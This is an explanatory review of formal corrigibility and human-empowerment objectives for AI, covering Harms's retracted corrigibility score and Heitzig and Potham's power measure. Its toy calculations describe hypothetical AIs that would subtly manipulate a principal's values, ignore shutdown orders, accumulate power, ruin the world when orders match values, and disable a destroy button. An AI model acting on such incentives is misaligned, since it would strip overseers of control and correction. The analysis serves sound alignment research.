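Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" when he published it. Apart from his doubts about sim, he noted that nothing in the formula corresponds to the word "robustly" in his English definition, so the agent isn't guaranteed to behave safely if its picture of the world is mistaken. No term rewards the agent for warning the principal about a problem she failed to foresee, and the formula doesn't settle how the agent should behave if it believes she is dead.

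### What the product charges for changing someone's values

Harms multiplies the two parts because adding them would require choosing a weight, and he does not know how to weigh them against each other. "How much value modification is 15 units of empowerment worth?" he asks, and he is unsure what the units would be. With multiplication, both parts have to be high for the score to be high.

But multiplication also sets an exchange rate. For any policy with positive empowerment, taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

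ln(score) = ln(empowerment) − KL

Adding 1 to KL therefore cancels out multiplying empowerment by about 2.7, and doubling empowerment offsets a KL of ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the KL of converting a 50/50 split of values almost wholly to one side. A policy that does this and has an empowerment of 100 scores about 50, more than a policy with an empowerment of 20 that changes nobody's values. This trade-off follows from using exp(−KL), not from anyone's decision that it was fair, and a different similarity function would change it. With exp(−2KL), for example, the same conversion would divide the score by about 4, and the first policy would still score higher, by 25 to 20.

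The penalty for changing Alice's values depends on what she would have wanted anyway. The intensive course has twice the empowerment of the gentle one, so it scores higher if its sim is above one half. If pizza would have been her favourite with probability 1/3, giving her the craving lowers sim to about 1/3, and the gentle course scores higher. If the probability is 0.9, sim is about 0.9, and the AI chooses the intensive course and gives her the craving.

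Small changes are cheaper still. Suppose Alice decides each morning how much to let the AI do, and her attitude lasts until the evening, when we measure both parts of the score. If she trusts the AI, it can reach an empowerment of 100. If she distrusts it, she restricts it to small tasks and it reaches only 20. Without interference, the two attitudes are equally likely. This added calculation shows what the AI gains by working on her attitude:

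| Chance that she trusts the AI | Expected empowerment | sim | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 60% | 68 | 0.98 | 67 |
| 74% | 79 | 0.89 | 70 |
| 90% | 92 | 0.69 | 64 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |

The score is highest when the AI raises her chance of trusting it to about 74%. Converting her completely scores lower than leaving her alone, so the similarity term prevents the most extreme manipulation in this example. It does not prevent all manipulation, because KL divergence barely rises as the distribution starts to move. Whenever a small shift in people's values brings a proportionate gain in empowerment, some shifting raises the score.

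### Teaching and protection

Sim measures how much the principal's values change but not how they change. If the AI discusses the history of philosophy with her and good arguments move her from 50/50 to 90/10, the score falls by 31%, as it would if the AI had brainwashed her to the same extent. Harms raised this problem himself, and added that the AI might even brainwash her into unlearning what it had taught her, since that would bring sim back to 1.

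Experimenters can separate two things that sim does not distinguish. Google DeepMind's (2026) study of harmful manipulation measured how often an AI changed people's minds and, separately, how often it tried to use manipulative tactics. An AI that tries such tactics and fails has a sim of 1, while an honest and convincing teacher has a lower one. The experiments included simulated investment decisions and choices between dietary supplements, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. A sim calculated for one domain may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same AI affects people's values in other domains.

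A reader of Harms's essay pointed out a further problem, which is that sim discourages the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others. Suppose a propagandist will move the principal's values from 50/50 to 90/10 unless somebody stops him. The null policy would then lead to the 90/10 split, so an AI that stands aside has a sim of 1. If the AI blocks the propaganda and her values stay at 50/50, its sim is 0.60. The reader thought this would hold even if the principal had asked for protection.

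Harms agreed and said the problem was worse. The AI could not even let the principal protect herself with general tools it had given her, such as a fortress. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would otherwise have manipulated her, to reproduce the values she would have had without the AI.

The same reader felt misled by the earlier essays in the series, which had seemed to present corrigibility as a way around the problem of understanding human values. The reader objected that an AI can hardly avoid manipulating those values if nobody understands what they are. Harms apologised for giving that impression and conceded that, under his formalism, the machine must learn roughly what people value to avoid disturbing it. He still saw an advantage in corrigibility because the designers do not need to supply that knowledge beforehand.

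This advantage is smaller than it may appear. The designers don't need to know whether Alice prefers cake or pizza, but they do need to decide, without help from Sim, which things in her head are values and which are beliefs, moods or habits.

### Comparing only the present moment

Harms answers the objection about protection by shortening the comparison to one minute. He imagines an AI that consults a quantum coin every minute and, with a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, does nothing for that minute. Otherwise it behaves normally. P(*V* | π<sub>0</sub>) describes what the principal would value if the AI had just done nothing for a minute, which is roughly what she values now.

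Under this version, the AI can build her a fortress when she asks for one. Over the years, her values may end up far from what they would have been if the AI had never done anything, but at any given moment they are almost the same as they would be if it had frozen for the past minute. The shorter comparison also avoids having to work out how the world would look after years of an idle AI. (People would probably have replaced it with another one, whose influence on them would then become part of the baseline.)

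The drawback is that the score barely penalises slow manipulation. Suppose the AI moves the principal from 50/50 to 90/10 by one percentage point a minute. By this report's own calculation, sim is above 0.999 for each of the 40 minutes. The product of all 40 values is about 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the same change in a single step. The AI could also say something at noon that changes what the principal wants at midnight. Sim would then be 1 throughout, because her values have not yet changed at noon, and freezing the AI for a minute at midnight would make no difference.

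Harms's essay suggests a partial remedy in which the AI would mainly try to empower the principal as she is now, but would also incur a smaller penalty for manipulating her past and future selves. He did not work out a formula for this, and any penalty that covers her future self raises again the question of which future to compare that self with.

### Influence that the principal has approved

Another reader proposed dropping the comparison and relying on what the principal wants now. If she doesn't want anyone to manipulate her future values, a corrigible AI will not try to. If she wants to stay informed but protected, it will try to find the balance she prefers.

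Harms rejected this with an example about himself. On Monday he wishes that by Tuesday he will want to exercise, but he does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that served his underlying wish might rearrange them anyway. He thinks a corrigible AI should leave his neurons alone and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. The reader replied that someone with such mixed feelings would want the AI to ask. Harms answered that the AI might not share his confusion, and that an AI confident of knowing his wishes could ignore his orders, as the mind-reading servants ignored Alice's.

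A stricter test would be whether she would agree to the influence if the AI described it to her. It would allow the philosophy lesson and the fortress but not secret propaganda. The result would still depend on the AI's description, and a capable AI could often choose one that she would accept. Commenting on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Paul Christiano agreed that nobody had yet defined corrigibility precisely, and added that no known training method would reliably produce it.

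In a third proposal, a reader suggested that the AI should track how much influence it is supposed to have in a given context and avoid exceeding it. If the principal says "teach me about philosophy", the AI would consider how much each straightforward way of doing so would change her values, then choose a typical one. If most ordinary lessons would move her from 50/50 to about 60/40, a lesson that moved her to 90/10 would be suspect, and so would one designed to keep her from learning anything that might change her mind. The AI would also ask her when it was unsure how much influence she wanted it to have.

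Harms found the idea promising but worried about how the AI would use such an influence budget. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with permission to teach philosophy might use up its allowance on the propagandist's message and collect the reward. The reader answered that the lesson should be typical in every respect, including the kind and amount of influence, and that an AI able to consider such a deal already had too much freedom. But the reader was not sure that the AI should always turn the propagandist down. An insurance company might offer to pay the principal to give up smoking, and he might be glad to take the money, so the AI could relay the offer and let him decide.

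## What an agent that maximised the score would do

Harms tested his score on the three-step shutdown game of 2015. *0. CAST* claimed that the score solved this toy problem better than any other solution Harms had seen.

### Keeping the button and obeying it

Harms writes the agent's final action as a lookup table with an entry for every combination of the principal's values and actions, which in effect assumes that the AI can see her values perfectly. He argues that this assumption makes no difference. Apart from the similarity term, the score depends on her values only through her actions, so he expects a table that lists only her actions to work just as well.

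Suppose her action expresses her values completely and the AI is strong enough to bring about any outcome. Harms reasoned that the best final action is then whatever ranks highest by the values she has expressed, which gives her a power of roughly

power ≈ E[*v*(best outcome by *v*) − *v*(best outcome by *v*′)]

where *v* and *v*′ are separate picks from the reference distribution *Q*. To reach this level, the AI has to use its first action to keep her values as they are, help her express them, and make sure that it can carry out whatever she orders.

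Suppose she values the outcome she wants at 100 and the other at 0, and the AI is 99% sure she wants it off. If it shuts down at once, she almost certainly gets what she wants, but her power is 0 because she could not have got anything else. If it waits and keeps the button working, her power is 50 with these values. So the AI waits, and stops when she presses the button.

This is the behaviour Harms was looking for, but the same reasoning also has less welcome results. If the principal falls unconscious before she can press the button, she has no power whatever the AI does next, so the score gives the AI no reason to stop, even if it knows that she wanted it to. The AI also has a reason to become more capable before anyone asks it for anything. If it can currently produce only outcomes worth 60 to whoever orders them, her power is 30, and gaining the ability to produce outcomes worth 100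 raises it to 50. The AI therefore expands its abilities to be ready for any order, although Harms lists low impact among the things that should follow from corrigibility.

The one-step version also leaves out the work the AI is supposed to do before anyone stops it. A version that includes this work must let the principal give at least two orders, such as "make paperclips" and later "shut down".

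### Averaging over time

Harms therefore gives each time step its own values, action and environment. There is still only one domain, because people can care about the future and the past as well as the present. Everything the principal values or does at other times counts as part of the environment for the current step. The score is then an average over all *T* steps:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/*T*) Σ empowerment<sub>*t*</sub>(π) × sim<sub>*t*</sub>(π)

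The score weights every step equally, so an early order never stops influencing the AI. If the principal tells the AI at the start to turn everything it can reach into paperclips, it will always keep some inclination to do so, however often she later explains that she has changed her mind. Harms was not sure whether this was a flaw or an advantage, since an early order to make the world good would also keep its influence if a brain tumour later damaged the principal's judgement.

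Shutdown is a clearer failure. An AI that shuts down can't follow orders from any of the principal's future selves, and together they can outweigh the person giving the order. In this added example, the score covers ten days. The principal's power on any day is 50 if the AI follows that day's order and 0 if it ignores the order or is already off, and sim is always 1. On the first day she orders it to shut down. If it obeys, the score is 50/10 = 5. If it ignores her and then follows her orders on the next nine days, the score is 450/10 = 45. The AI would be indifferent between obeying and ignoring a shutdown order on the ninth day, and would prefer to obey one only on the tenth.

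The AI may also refuse to spend resources, in case a future principal wants them for something else. Evidence about what she will want does not change this, because the score evaluates her future power using *Q*, which contains every possible set of values. The AI therefore keeps its options open even if it is certain that she will want it switched off on every remaining day.

Over long periods, the similarity term can also reward the AI for changing the principal's values. People would probably replace an idle AI. If the replacement would have moved the principal's values from an even split to 90/10, the real AI can raise its sim from 0.60 to 1 by making the same change. Harms points out that this can reinforce itself, because a replacement with the same design would have the same incentive, making it more likely that it too would have changed her values.

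He thought that any one of these results was a good enough reason to reject the averaged score.

### Giving more weight to the present

He proposes fixing this by giving the present much more weight than the past or future. But a policy specifies what the agent does at all times, so no moment in it counts as the present.

Harms gets around this by dividing the policy into one lookup table for each action. The averaged score allows these tables to differ, as if the AI always knew the time step. A real machine has to work that out from clocks and memories, so he requires all the tables to be identical. The AI can still behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday, because it can see what it did on Monday. But if it cannot tell the two days apart, it has to choose its action in the same way on both.

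The AI then estimates which step it is in, and the score weights each step by the probability the AI assigns to it. (The AI acts twice in each step, so it also estimates which of the two actions it is taking.) The more confident it is about the time, the more it concentrates on the present principal. In the ten-day example, suppose the AI is 91% sure that it is the first day and gives each of the other nine days a 1% chance. Obeying the shutdown order now scores 0.91 × 50 = 45.5, and ignoring it scores 9 × 0.01 × 50 = 4.5.

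The AI's obedience therefore depends on knowing which day it is. If it did not know which of the ten days it was, it would weight them all equally again, and the argument for ignoring a shutdown order would apply again. Harms worried that putting all the weight on the present might be too extreme. He suggested spreading some of it over nearby steps and hoped that this might lead the AI to check with its principal, though he called this wishful thinking.

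A reader also worried that an AI that cares only about today's principal would have a reason to modify itself so that tomorrow it still serves today's principal and not tomorrow's. Harms answered that a truly corrigible agent would instead tell the principal that its future self might stop listening to her present self, and ask whether she wanted to fix that. He thought the implications of his formula would depend on who gives which orders. If almost everybody in *Q* who would say "make paperclips" values nothing but paperclips, the AI serves them best by preventing anyone from redirecting it later. Harms agreed that this would be a problem.

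The goal "as many paperclips as possible" seems likely under *Q*, which gives more weight to simpler values. That goal is much simpler than the values of a factory manager who wants a few boxes of paperclips and the freedom to order something else tomorrow.

The same reader asked what would happen if the principal ordered a shutdown halfway through a task. The AI might better serve the values behind her first order by preventing her from giving another. Harms began a reply that grew long and mathematical.

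### An order that triggers ruin

In November 2025 Harms reported a much worse flaw in the formalism, which he had found while working on a toy problem. It affects even the one-step version and comes from the average he subtracts to calculate power.

To make the flaw easier to see, he assumes that people's orders reveal their values exactly and that the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Its behaviour is then a rule *f* with two inputs. One is the set of values the principal really has, which the AI can read in her face or by some other means, and the other is the set of values her order expresses. Power becomes

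power = E[*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))]

The face shows *v*′ in both parts, but the order expresses *v* in the part that Harms adds and *v*′ in the part that he subtracts.

He had reasoned that the AI would follow the order. In the added part, the order specifies exactly which values are used to judge the outcome. In the subtracted part, the AI has no information about those values, so it can do little to make the outcome bad by their standard. If it stopped following orders, it would also risk lowering the added part.

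But the AI can compare its two inputs. If they differ, the AI must be in the added part, and it should follow the order. If they match, it may be in either part. When *v* and *v*′ happen to coincide, both parts contain the same outcome and cancel, so a bad outcome doesn't change the score. In every other case where the inputs match, the AI is in the subtracted part, where a bad outcome raises the score.

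This added example shows the effect with two equally likely value functions. A cake lover values cake at 100 and pizza at 0, and a pizza lover has the opposite values. The AI can also ruin the world, which both value at −100. The table gives the difference between the added and subtracted parts for each combination of *v* and *v*′:

| *v* | *v*′ | Obey every order | Ruin the world if the order matches her values, otherwise obey |
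| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cake | Cake | 100 − 100 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Cake | Pizza | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (−100) = 200 |
| Pizza | Cake | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (−100) = 200 |
| Pizza | Pizza | 100 − 100 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Average | | 50 | 100 |

Ruin scores twice as much as obedience, and still does with more value functions of the same kind. With ten such functions, obedience scores 90 and ruin scores 180.

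In practice, people's orders nearly always match their values, so the AI would nearly always ruin the world. In the shutdown game, it would protect the button, help the principal express herself and leave her values alone, as the obedient AI would. If she then pressed the button because she wanted the AI off, it would ruin the world. It would shut down only if she had pressed the button by mistake.

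The rest of the score does not prevent this. The similarity term stays at 1 because the AI acts after she has formed her values and given her order. Subtracting the power she would have under the null policy lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking.

Harms describes the result as an AI that seeks whatever is terrible according to as many likely values as possible. It could easily do this by making itself incorrigible and turning as much of the universe as it can into garbage. He adds that it might torture people and try to do the same to aliens.

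### Why the dinner example did not reveal it

The flaw could not have shown up in the example of Queen Alice's dinner, because the *Q* used there makes every dish worth 0 on average. The subtracted part is then 0 whatever the servants bring, so they gain nothing by trying to make it worse.

These figures are this report's own calculations and assume that nobody orders the wrong dish by mistake. Power is 50 if the servants obey orders and can see people's favourites in their faces. It falls to 25 if they bring one of the other dishes whenever the order matches the favourite they see. But if the kitchen also has spoiled food that everybody values at −100, bringing that instead raises power to 100 and becomes the best policy.

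The strength of the incentive under the *Q* that Harms proposed is therefore unclear. If *Q* gave every value function the same weight as its opposite, no outcome would be bad on average, and the AI would gain nothing from ruin. Weighting by simplicity might come fairly close to this, because describing the opposite of a value function takes only a few extra bits. But the AI needs only one outcome that is bad on average under *Q*, and it can search for the worst. Harms assumes that such outcomes exist.

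The AI also needs to see the principal's real values separately from her order. Predicting them from her past is not enough, because the definition holds her past fixed while it varies her values, so the prediction would stay the same. In the two-value example, an AI that concluded from Alice's past that she loves cake, and ruined the world whenever she ordered it, would score only 25. The ruinous policy requires a signal of her current values, such as her expression or tone of voice. Harms's causal graph allows such a signal through the arrow that runs directly from values to the domain.

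### Dropping the subtraction

Harms considered two repairs. The simpler one removes the subtracted average and keeps only the part in which the order comes from *v*. In the two-value example, obedience then scores 100 and the ruinous policy scores 0.

The drawback is that the AI no longer needs an order to score well. Suppose that the principal mumbles, that everybody in *Q* would have mumbled the same thing, and that 60% of them want cake while 40% want pizza. Under the original definition, her power is 0 whatever the AI brings. Under the repaired one, cake scores 60 and pizza scores 40, so the AI brings cake. Harms worries that if most values would benefit from an AI with more power, and the principal's words are ambiguous, the AI might accumulate power until she makes herself clear. It would still have a reason to offer her a clear way to express herself, since it could then score 100.

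The AI may ignore even a clear order. Suppose people order the wrong thing 10% of the time, so that obedience scores 90, and some outcome is worth 95 to everybody. The AI then does best by producing that outcome whatever anyone says. The subtraction had prevented this by cancelling out benefits that people get regardless of what they order.

One reader thought this version might be acceptable if a learned distribution over people's fairly short-term goals replaced *Q*. When an order was unclear, the AI would then at least fall back on things people commonly want. But it would still be acting on the majority's preferences without an instruction from its principal.

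The repair also depends on tiny differences in score. With a thousand value functions like the ones above, obedience scores 100 and the ruinous policy scores 99.8, because the order matches the values in only one draw in a thousand. An exact maximiser would still obey, but the formula gives almost no weight to the case where someone asks for what she really wants, which is the usual case once people use the system.

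A reviewer of the essays suggested a compromise that halves the subtracted average, though he conceded that this would not stop the AI from accumulating resources to hand over to the user. The compromise works in the two-value example, where obedience scores 75 and ruin scores 50. The two policies tie at about 83 with three value functions, and with four, obedience scores 87.5 and ruin scores 100. Halving the reward for bad outcomes therefore helps only when the order and the values match by chance often enough for the AI's mistakes to lower its score.

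### Another layer of counterfactual values

Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction but removes the AI's ability to gain from comparing the order with her face. The AI has to learn to ignore what it sees there. Harms rejects the seemingly simpler assumption that the AI cannot see her values at all, because the AI has to act in the real world. If designers select a policy using a model in which the AI cannot see her values, but in reality it can, nobody knows how the policy will behave.

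He therefore picks a third value function, *v*\*, from *Q*. In the subtracted average, the order still comes from *v*′, but the face now shows *v*\*. The order and the face are unrelated in both averages, so the AI can no longer use a match between them to work out which average it is in. In the two-value example, the ruinous policy averages 0 in the added part. In the subtracted part, it ruins the world half the time and otherwise delivers something worth 50 on average, for an overall average of −25. Its score is 0 − (−25) = 25, which is lower than the 50 that obedience still scores.

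But the minus sign still rewards the AI for outcomes that people with other values hate. Suppose the AI can carry out each order in a spiteful way, so that the result is worth 95 to anyone who shares the values behind the order and −100 to anyone who does not. The added part is then 95 and the subtracted part is (95 − 100)/2 = −2.5, for a score of 97.5. These are the scores of all three policies under each definition:

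| Policy | Original power | Without the subtraction | With the extra layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey every order | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Ruin the world if the order matches her values, otherwise obey | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Carry out every order spitefully | 97.5 | 95 | 97.5 |

The spiteful policy does not need to see anyone's face. It follows every order, and the person who gives the order loses very little. This might not matter when only one person's dinner is at stake, but a powerful AI could do what its principal asked and still make the world nearly as bad as possible for everybody who wanted something else.

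Harms had noticed this incentive in his original 2024 essay, where he observed that an AI could raise empowerment by making the worlds that suit some simple values look terrible by other values. He called this somewhat worrying and thought it needed more work. The flaw he found the following year comes from the same subtracted term, but the AI exploits it differently.

He was not satisfied with the extra layer either. It further complicates an already complicated definition, keeps the minus sign, and does not seem to him to express what power means.

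### Seventeen months without a serious check

Harms concluded that it was best to abandon the formalism, except as a cautionary tale. His main lesson was not to trust his mathematics. He also recommends extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values, even counterfactual ones. He still believes that corrigibility is the best single goal for a powerful AI, if people insist on building one.

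That position does not depend on the formula, since *0. CAST* had already said that the measure almost certainly failed to capture what he meant by corrigibility. But the failure removes the only evidence he had offered that his English definition could be turned into a score that produces the right behaviour. He had also been wrong about the problem he built the score to solve. The doubts he published in 2024 were mainly about the similarity term, robustness and time. Apart from his brief remark about the subtracted term, the one-step shutdown game looked like a success.

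The formula had been public since June 2024. In June 2025, five months before the retraction, Potham and Harms published their proposal to build AI systems around empowerment. Harms said in his defence that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem. He also admitted that few people had examined the mathematics and that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at MIRI had checked it seriously.

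Readers' votes suggest that they paid less attention to the essay containing the formula than to Harms's essay about the flaws. On the forum where he published them, the first had 26 points, fewer than any of the other five essays that followed the overview, and the second had 109. One reviewer considered the series underrated and wrote that he thought about it more than about all the forum's other posts of 2024 combined. But he had not paid much attention to the formalism, and he did not see why it would matter for current ways of building AI.

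Finding the flaw takes no advanced mathematics. The two-value example has only four cases, and anyone who had tried the ruinous policy on it could have seen the problem, but nobody had looked for a policy that scored better than obedience. After the retraction, one reader suggested presenting the broken formula as an exercise, with the hopeful argument for it and a warning that it was dangerously wrong, so that others could practise finding the error.

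## Human power as the number of goals people can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by listing the goals she might have and adding up how likely she would be to reach each one if she tried. It doesn't estimate which goals she actually has, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and derives much of it from axioms. The new measure is very different from Harms's, although Potham worked with Harms on the 2025 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's overriding objective.

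### From goals to bits

A goal here is a set of states of the world. "Alice has pizza", for example, covers every state in which she has pizza. Her capability *C* for a goal *g* in state *s* is the probability that she reaches the goal if she pursues it, discounted for delay:

- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 1 if the goal already holds in *s*.
- *C*(*s*, *g*) = 0 if the world has reached a final state and the goal does not hold.
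- Otherwise, *C*(*s*, *g*) = γ × the average of *C* over the possible next states.

With γ = 0.9, her capability for a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The AI needs a model of how she would pursue each goal, including the mistakes she would make, so a goal that she could reach but would probably miss by making mistakes counts for less.

Her power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

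power(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, no discounting and only final outcomes counted as goals, Alice has 1 bit of power if she can choose between two certain outcomes, because the sum is 1² + 1² = 2. If she can choose between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, she can reach each outcome with probability 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits, the same as if she had no choice and only one possible outcome. With ζ = 1, the coin tosses would score 1 bit, as much as the two certain outcomes.

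The argument for ζ = 2 is that it puts full control and complete helplessness equally far from 0. A person who can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of power. If each outcome happens with probability 1/*k* whatever she does, she has −log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. But the 2026 version requires every state to belong to some goal, so the present state always adds 1 to the sum and power can't be negative. The symmetry between control and helplessness holds only in simplified examples that break that requirement.

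### Adding up people, time and risk

The AI is supposed to serve everybody, so the next level combines the power of all the people in the model:

total power(*s*) = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ × power of each person</sup>

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the least powerful people get. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each. Each contributes 1/2 to the sum, which is therefore 1, so total power is 0. If the AI takes away the first person's only choice, her term rises to 1. The sum then stays above 1, and total power below 0, however powerful the second person becomes.

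This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people who have 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5, and the AI can compensate for the loss of one person's bit by raising the other two above 2 bits each. ξ would have to be about 33 to prevent any gains by eight billion others from compensating for the loss of one person's last bit.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows why an AI that empowers people should take bystanders into account. Assistants that served one user disempowered a bystander in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds generated for the study, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities.

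The total also depends on who is on the list. One person with 1 bit gives a total of 1, but adding a second person with 1 bit lowers it to 0. The model keeps the list fixed, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a large-scale system would raise questions about population ethics and who counts as human.

Finally, they combine total power *P* over time and over the different ways events might go:

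long-term power = −log<sub>2</sub> E[(Σ γ<sub>r</sub><sup>*t*</sup> 2<sup>−η*P*<sub>*t*</sub></sup>)<sup>ρ</sup>]

Here *t* counts steps from now, γ<sub>r</sub> is the AI's discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. A positive η favours spreading power evenly over time. For example, with η = 1 and no discounting, a total power of 1 bit today and 1 bit tomorrow gives a sum of 1, while 0 bits today and 2 bits tomorrow gives 1.25, and a larger sum means a lower score. A positive ρ similarly penalises uncertainty.

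The table separates what follows from the axioms from what Heitzig and Potham choose:

| Level | What the axioms force | What remains a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One goal | An increasing function of an average over the next states | Plain discounting, as the simplest option |
| One person | The logarithm of a sum of capabilities raised to ζ, with ζ above 1 | The value of ζ and the list of goals |
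| All people | A sum in which the least powerful weigh most | The value of ξ |
| Time | One of three forms | The form that favours an even spread |
| Uncertainty | One of three forms | The form that penalises uncertainty |

For one person, the formula follows from requirements such as these: adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, delaying all goals equally never changes a ranking, and the powers from two independent situations add together. ζ exceeds 1 because of an axiom that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. Someone who prefers many uncertain prospects to a few reliable ones can reject that axiom.

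The AI maximises long-term human power only softly, choosing better actions more often but giving every action some probability. With a softness parameter of 5, it is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and hope that an AI which doesn't push the score to its maximum will do less damage to those aspects.

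### What changes without Harms's subtraction

Improving one person's chance of reaching any goal always raises this measure if everything else stays the same, because the minus signs in the formulas come in pairs and cancel. The policy that broke Harms's measure by ruining the world when an order matches the principal's values therefore scores very badly. A cake lover who orders cake and a pizza lover who orders pizza both get ruin, so neither can reach their goal.

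But without a subtraction, people can score well even if they have no influence. Suppose Alice's possible goals include a hot dinner, a filling dinner and a cheap dinner, and the servants always bring the same hot, filling, cheap stew. All three goals have a capability of 1, so her power is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. She would score lower if she had a real choice between two dishes that each satisfied one goal. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper suggests using goals that never overlap, which avoids the problem, but the 2026 axioms allow overlap.

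The list of goals serves the same purpose as Harms's reference distribution and is just as difficult to choose. If the list has 1,000 goals about wallpaper and two about the off switch, full control over the wallpaper is worth about 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for full control over the switch. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals may have many more variations than others. They suggest, as one alternative, making every possible state a goal, but the result then depends on which details the AI's model of the world distinguishes.

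### Goals compared with bits of influence

Channel capacity, the older measure of control, doesn't refer to goals. For the two coin tosses it is 1 bit, because Alice's choice of coin can always be inferred from the outcome, but her power with ζ = 2 is 0.

Heitzig and Potham prove a lower bound on the power of a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice and whose goals are the individual outcomes. With ζ = 1, her power is at least the channel capacity. For a larger ζ, it is at least a version of capacity that subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know her action. For the coin tosses with ζ = 2, the bound is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, which equals her power.

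The connection no longer holds when people make mistakes. If Alice presses the wrong one of two reliable buttons 10% of the time, the capacity is still 1 bit, but her power is log<sub>2</sub>(2 × 0.9²), or about 0.70 bits.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which channel capacity and the number of reachable goals favour opposite policies. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under the first AI policy, she can flip one of seven switches at each step, or none, but no goal depends on the switches. She can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, which is 9 bits of channel capacity, but can't reach any of her goals. Under the second policy, the switches do nothing and she can reach whichever goal she likes, but only 13 histories are possible, which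 is 3.7 bits. An AI that maximised channel capacity would therefore choose the first policy.

A second example concerns the mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome. Suppose that 90% of the time, a control panel delivers whichever of two goals she pursues. If somebody swaps the wires so that each control delivers the other goal, an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about her goal from the outcome, but she never reaches it. Her capability drops from 0.9 to 0, so a measure based on capability detects the swap.

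The measures agree more often in ordinary conditions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by channel capacity and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the environments contained useless switches. Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the paper's derivations, but readers can check both examples by hand.

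### The key and the locked door

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one small gridworld with a robot and a human. The human wanted to reach a green square but was behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know about the green square and counted every open cell as a possible goal.

The robot first learned how the human would behave for each goal, and then learned which of its own actions raised the human's long-term power. In both phases it used tables with an entry for each situation and action. The settings included ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and a softness parameter of 5. Heitzig and Potham ran the training five times with different random seeds, and each time the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way.

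The result shows that a robot with this objective can behave helpfully without guessing what the human wants. It is only weak evidence for this measure, because opening the door also increases the human's channel capacity. It is not evidence about corrigibility, because the human could not give the robot orders or stop it. The 2026 paper contains no experiment and leaves tests and scalable estimation to a companion paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

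### Confirmations, commitments and menus

The rest of the evidence about behaviour comes from calculations on toy problems. In one of them, a person wants the AI to do task A or task B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the AI obeys her first order, her capability for each task is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it asks her to confirm once, two correct answers complete the right task 81% of the time, two wrong ones complete the wrong task 1% of the time, and otherwise they start again. Her capability rises to about 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the extra delay, so the AI asks once. (The 2025 paper said twice, because its formula left out part of the delay.)

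This calculation assumes that the AI's objective counts only her present power. If it also counts her future power, the AI has another reason to wait, since she cannot change her mind once it carries out an irreversible order. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because she could not reach her goal otherwise. Such a delay may be welcome before a demolition, but not when somebody is trying to stop a machine that is already doing damage.

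The AI also has a reason to tell people what it will do. Suppose it offers a person two unlabelled buttons, one for each task. They have to guess, so they reach either goal with probability 1/2 and their power is log<sub>2</sub>(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the AI just does task A, their power is 0. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, their power is 1 bit, provided they make no mistakes.

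The 2025 version gets this result partly by assuming that people expect the worst action the AI has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. The 2026 version proves a similar result for a perfectly rational person who thinks the AI might do anything it has not ruled out.

They also argue that the AI will not overwhelm people with options. If a person chooses correctly more often when there are fewer options, the number that maximises her power is about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a higher β means that she makes fewer mistakes. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, however, the AI offers her 19 options and she picks the right one only 53% of the time. With 5 options she would be right 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. For any fairly reliable person, ζ = 2 leads the AI to offer so many options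 that she chooses wrongly about half the time.

### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham consider an AI with two buttons, either of which it can disable. One lets a person pause and restart the AI, and the other destroys it permanently. A working button adds to the person's power by giving her another choice, but pressing it takes away the AI's help. They conclude that for most parameter values the AI will keep the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

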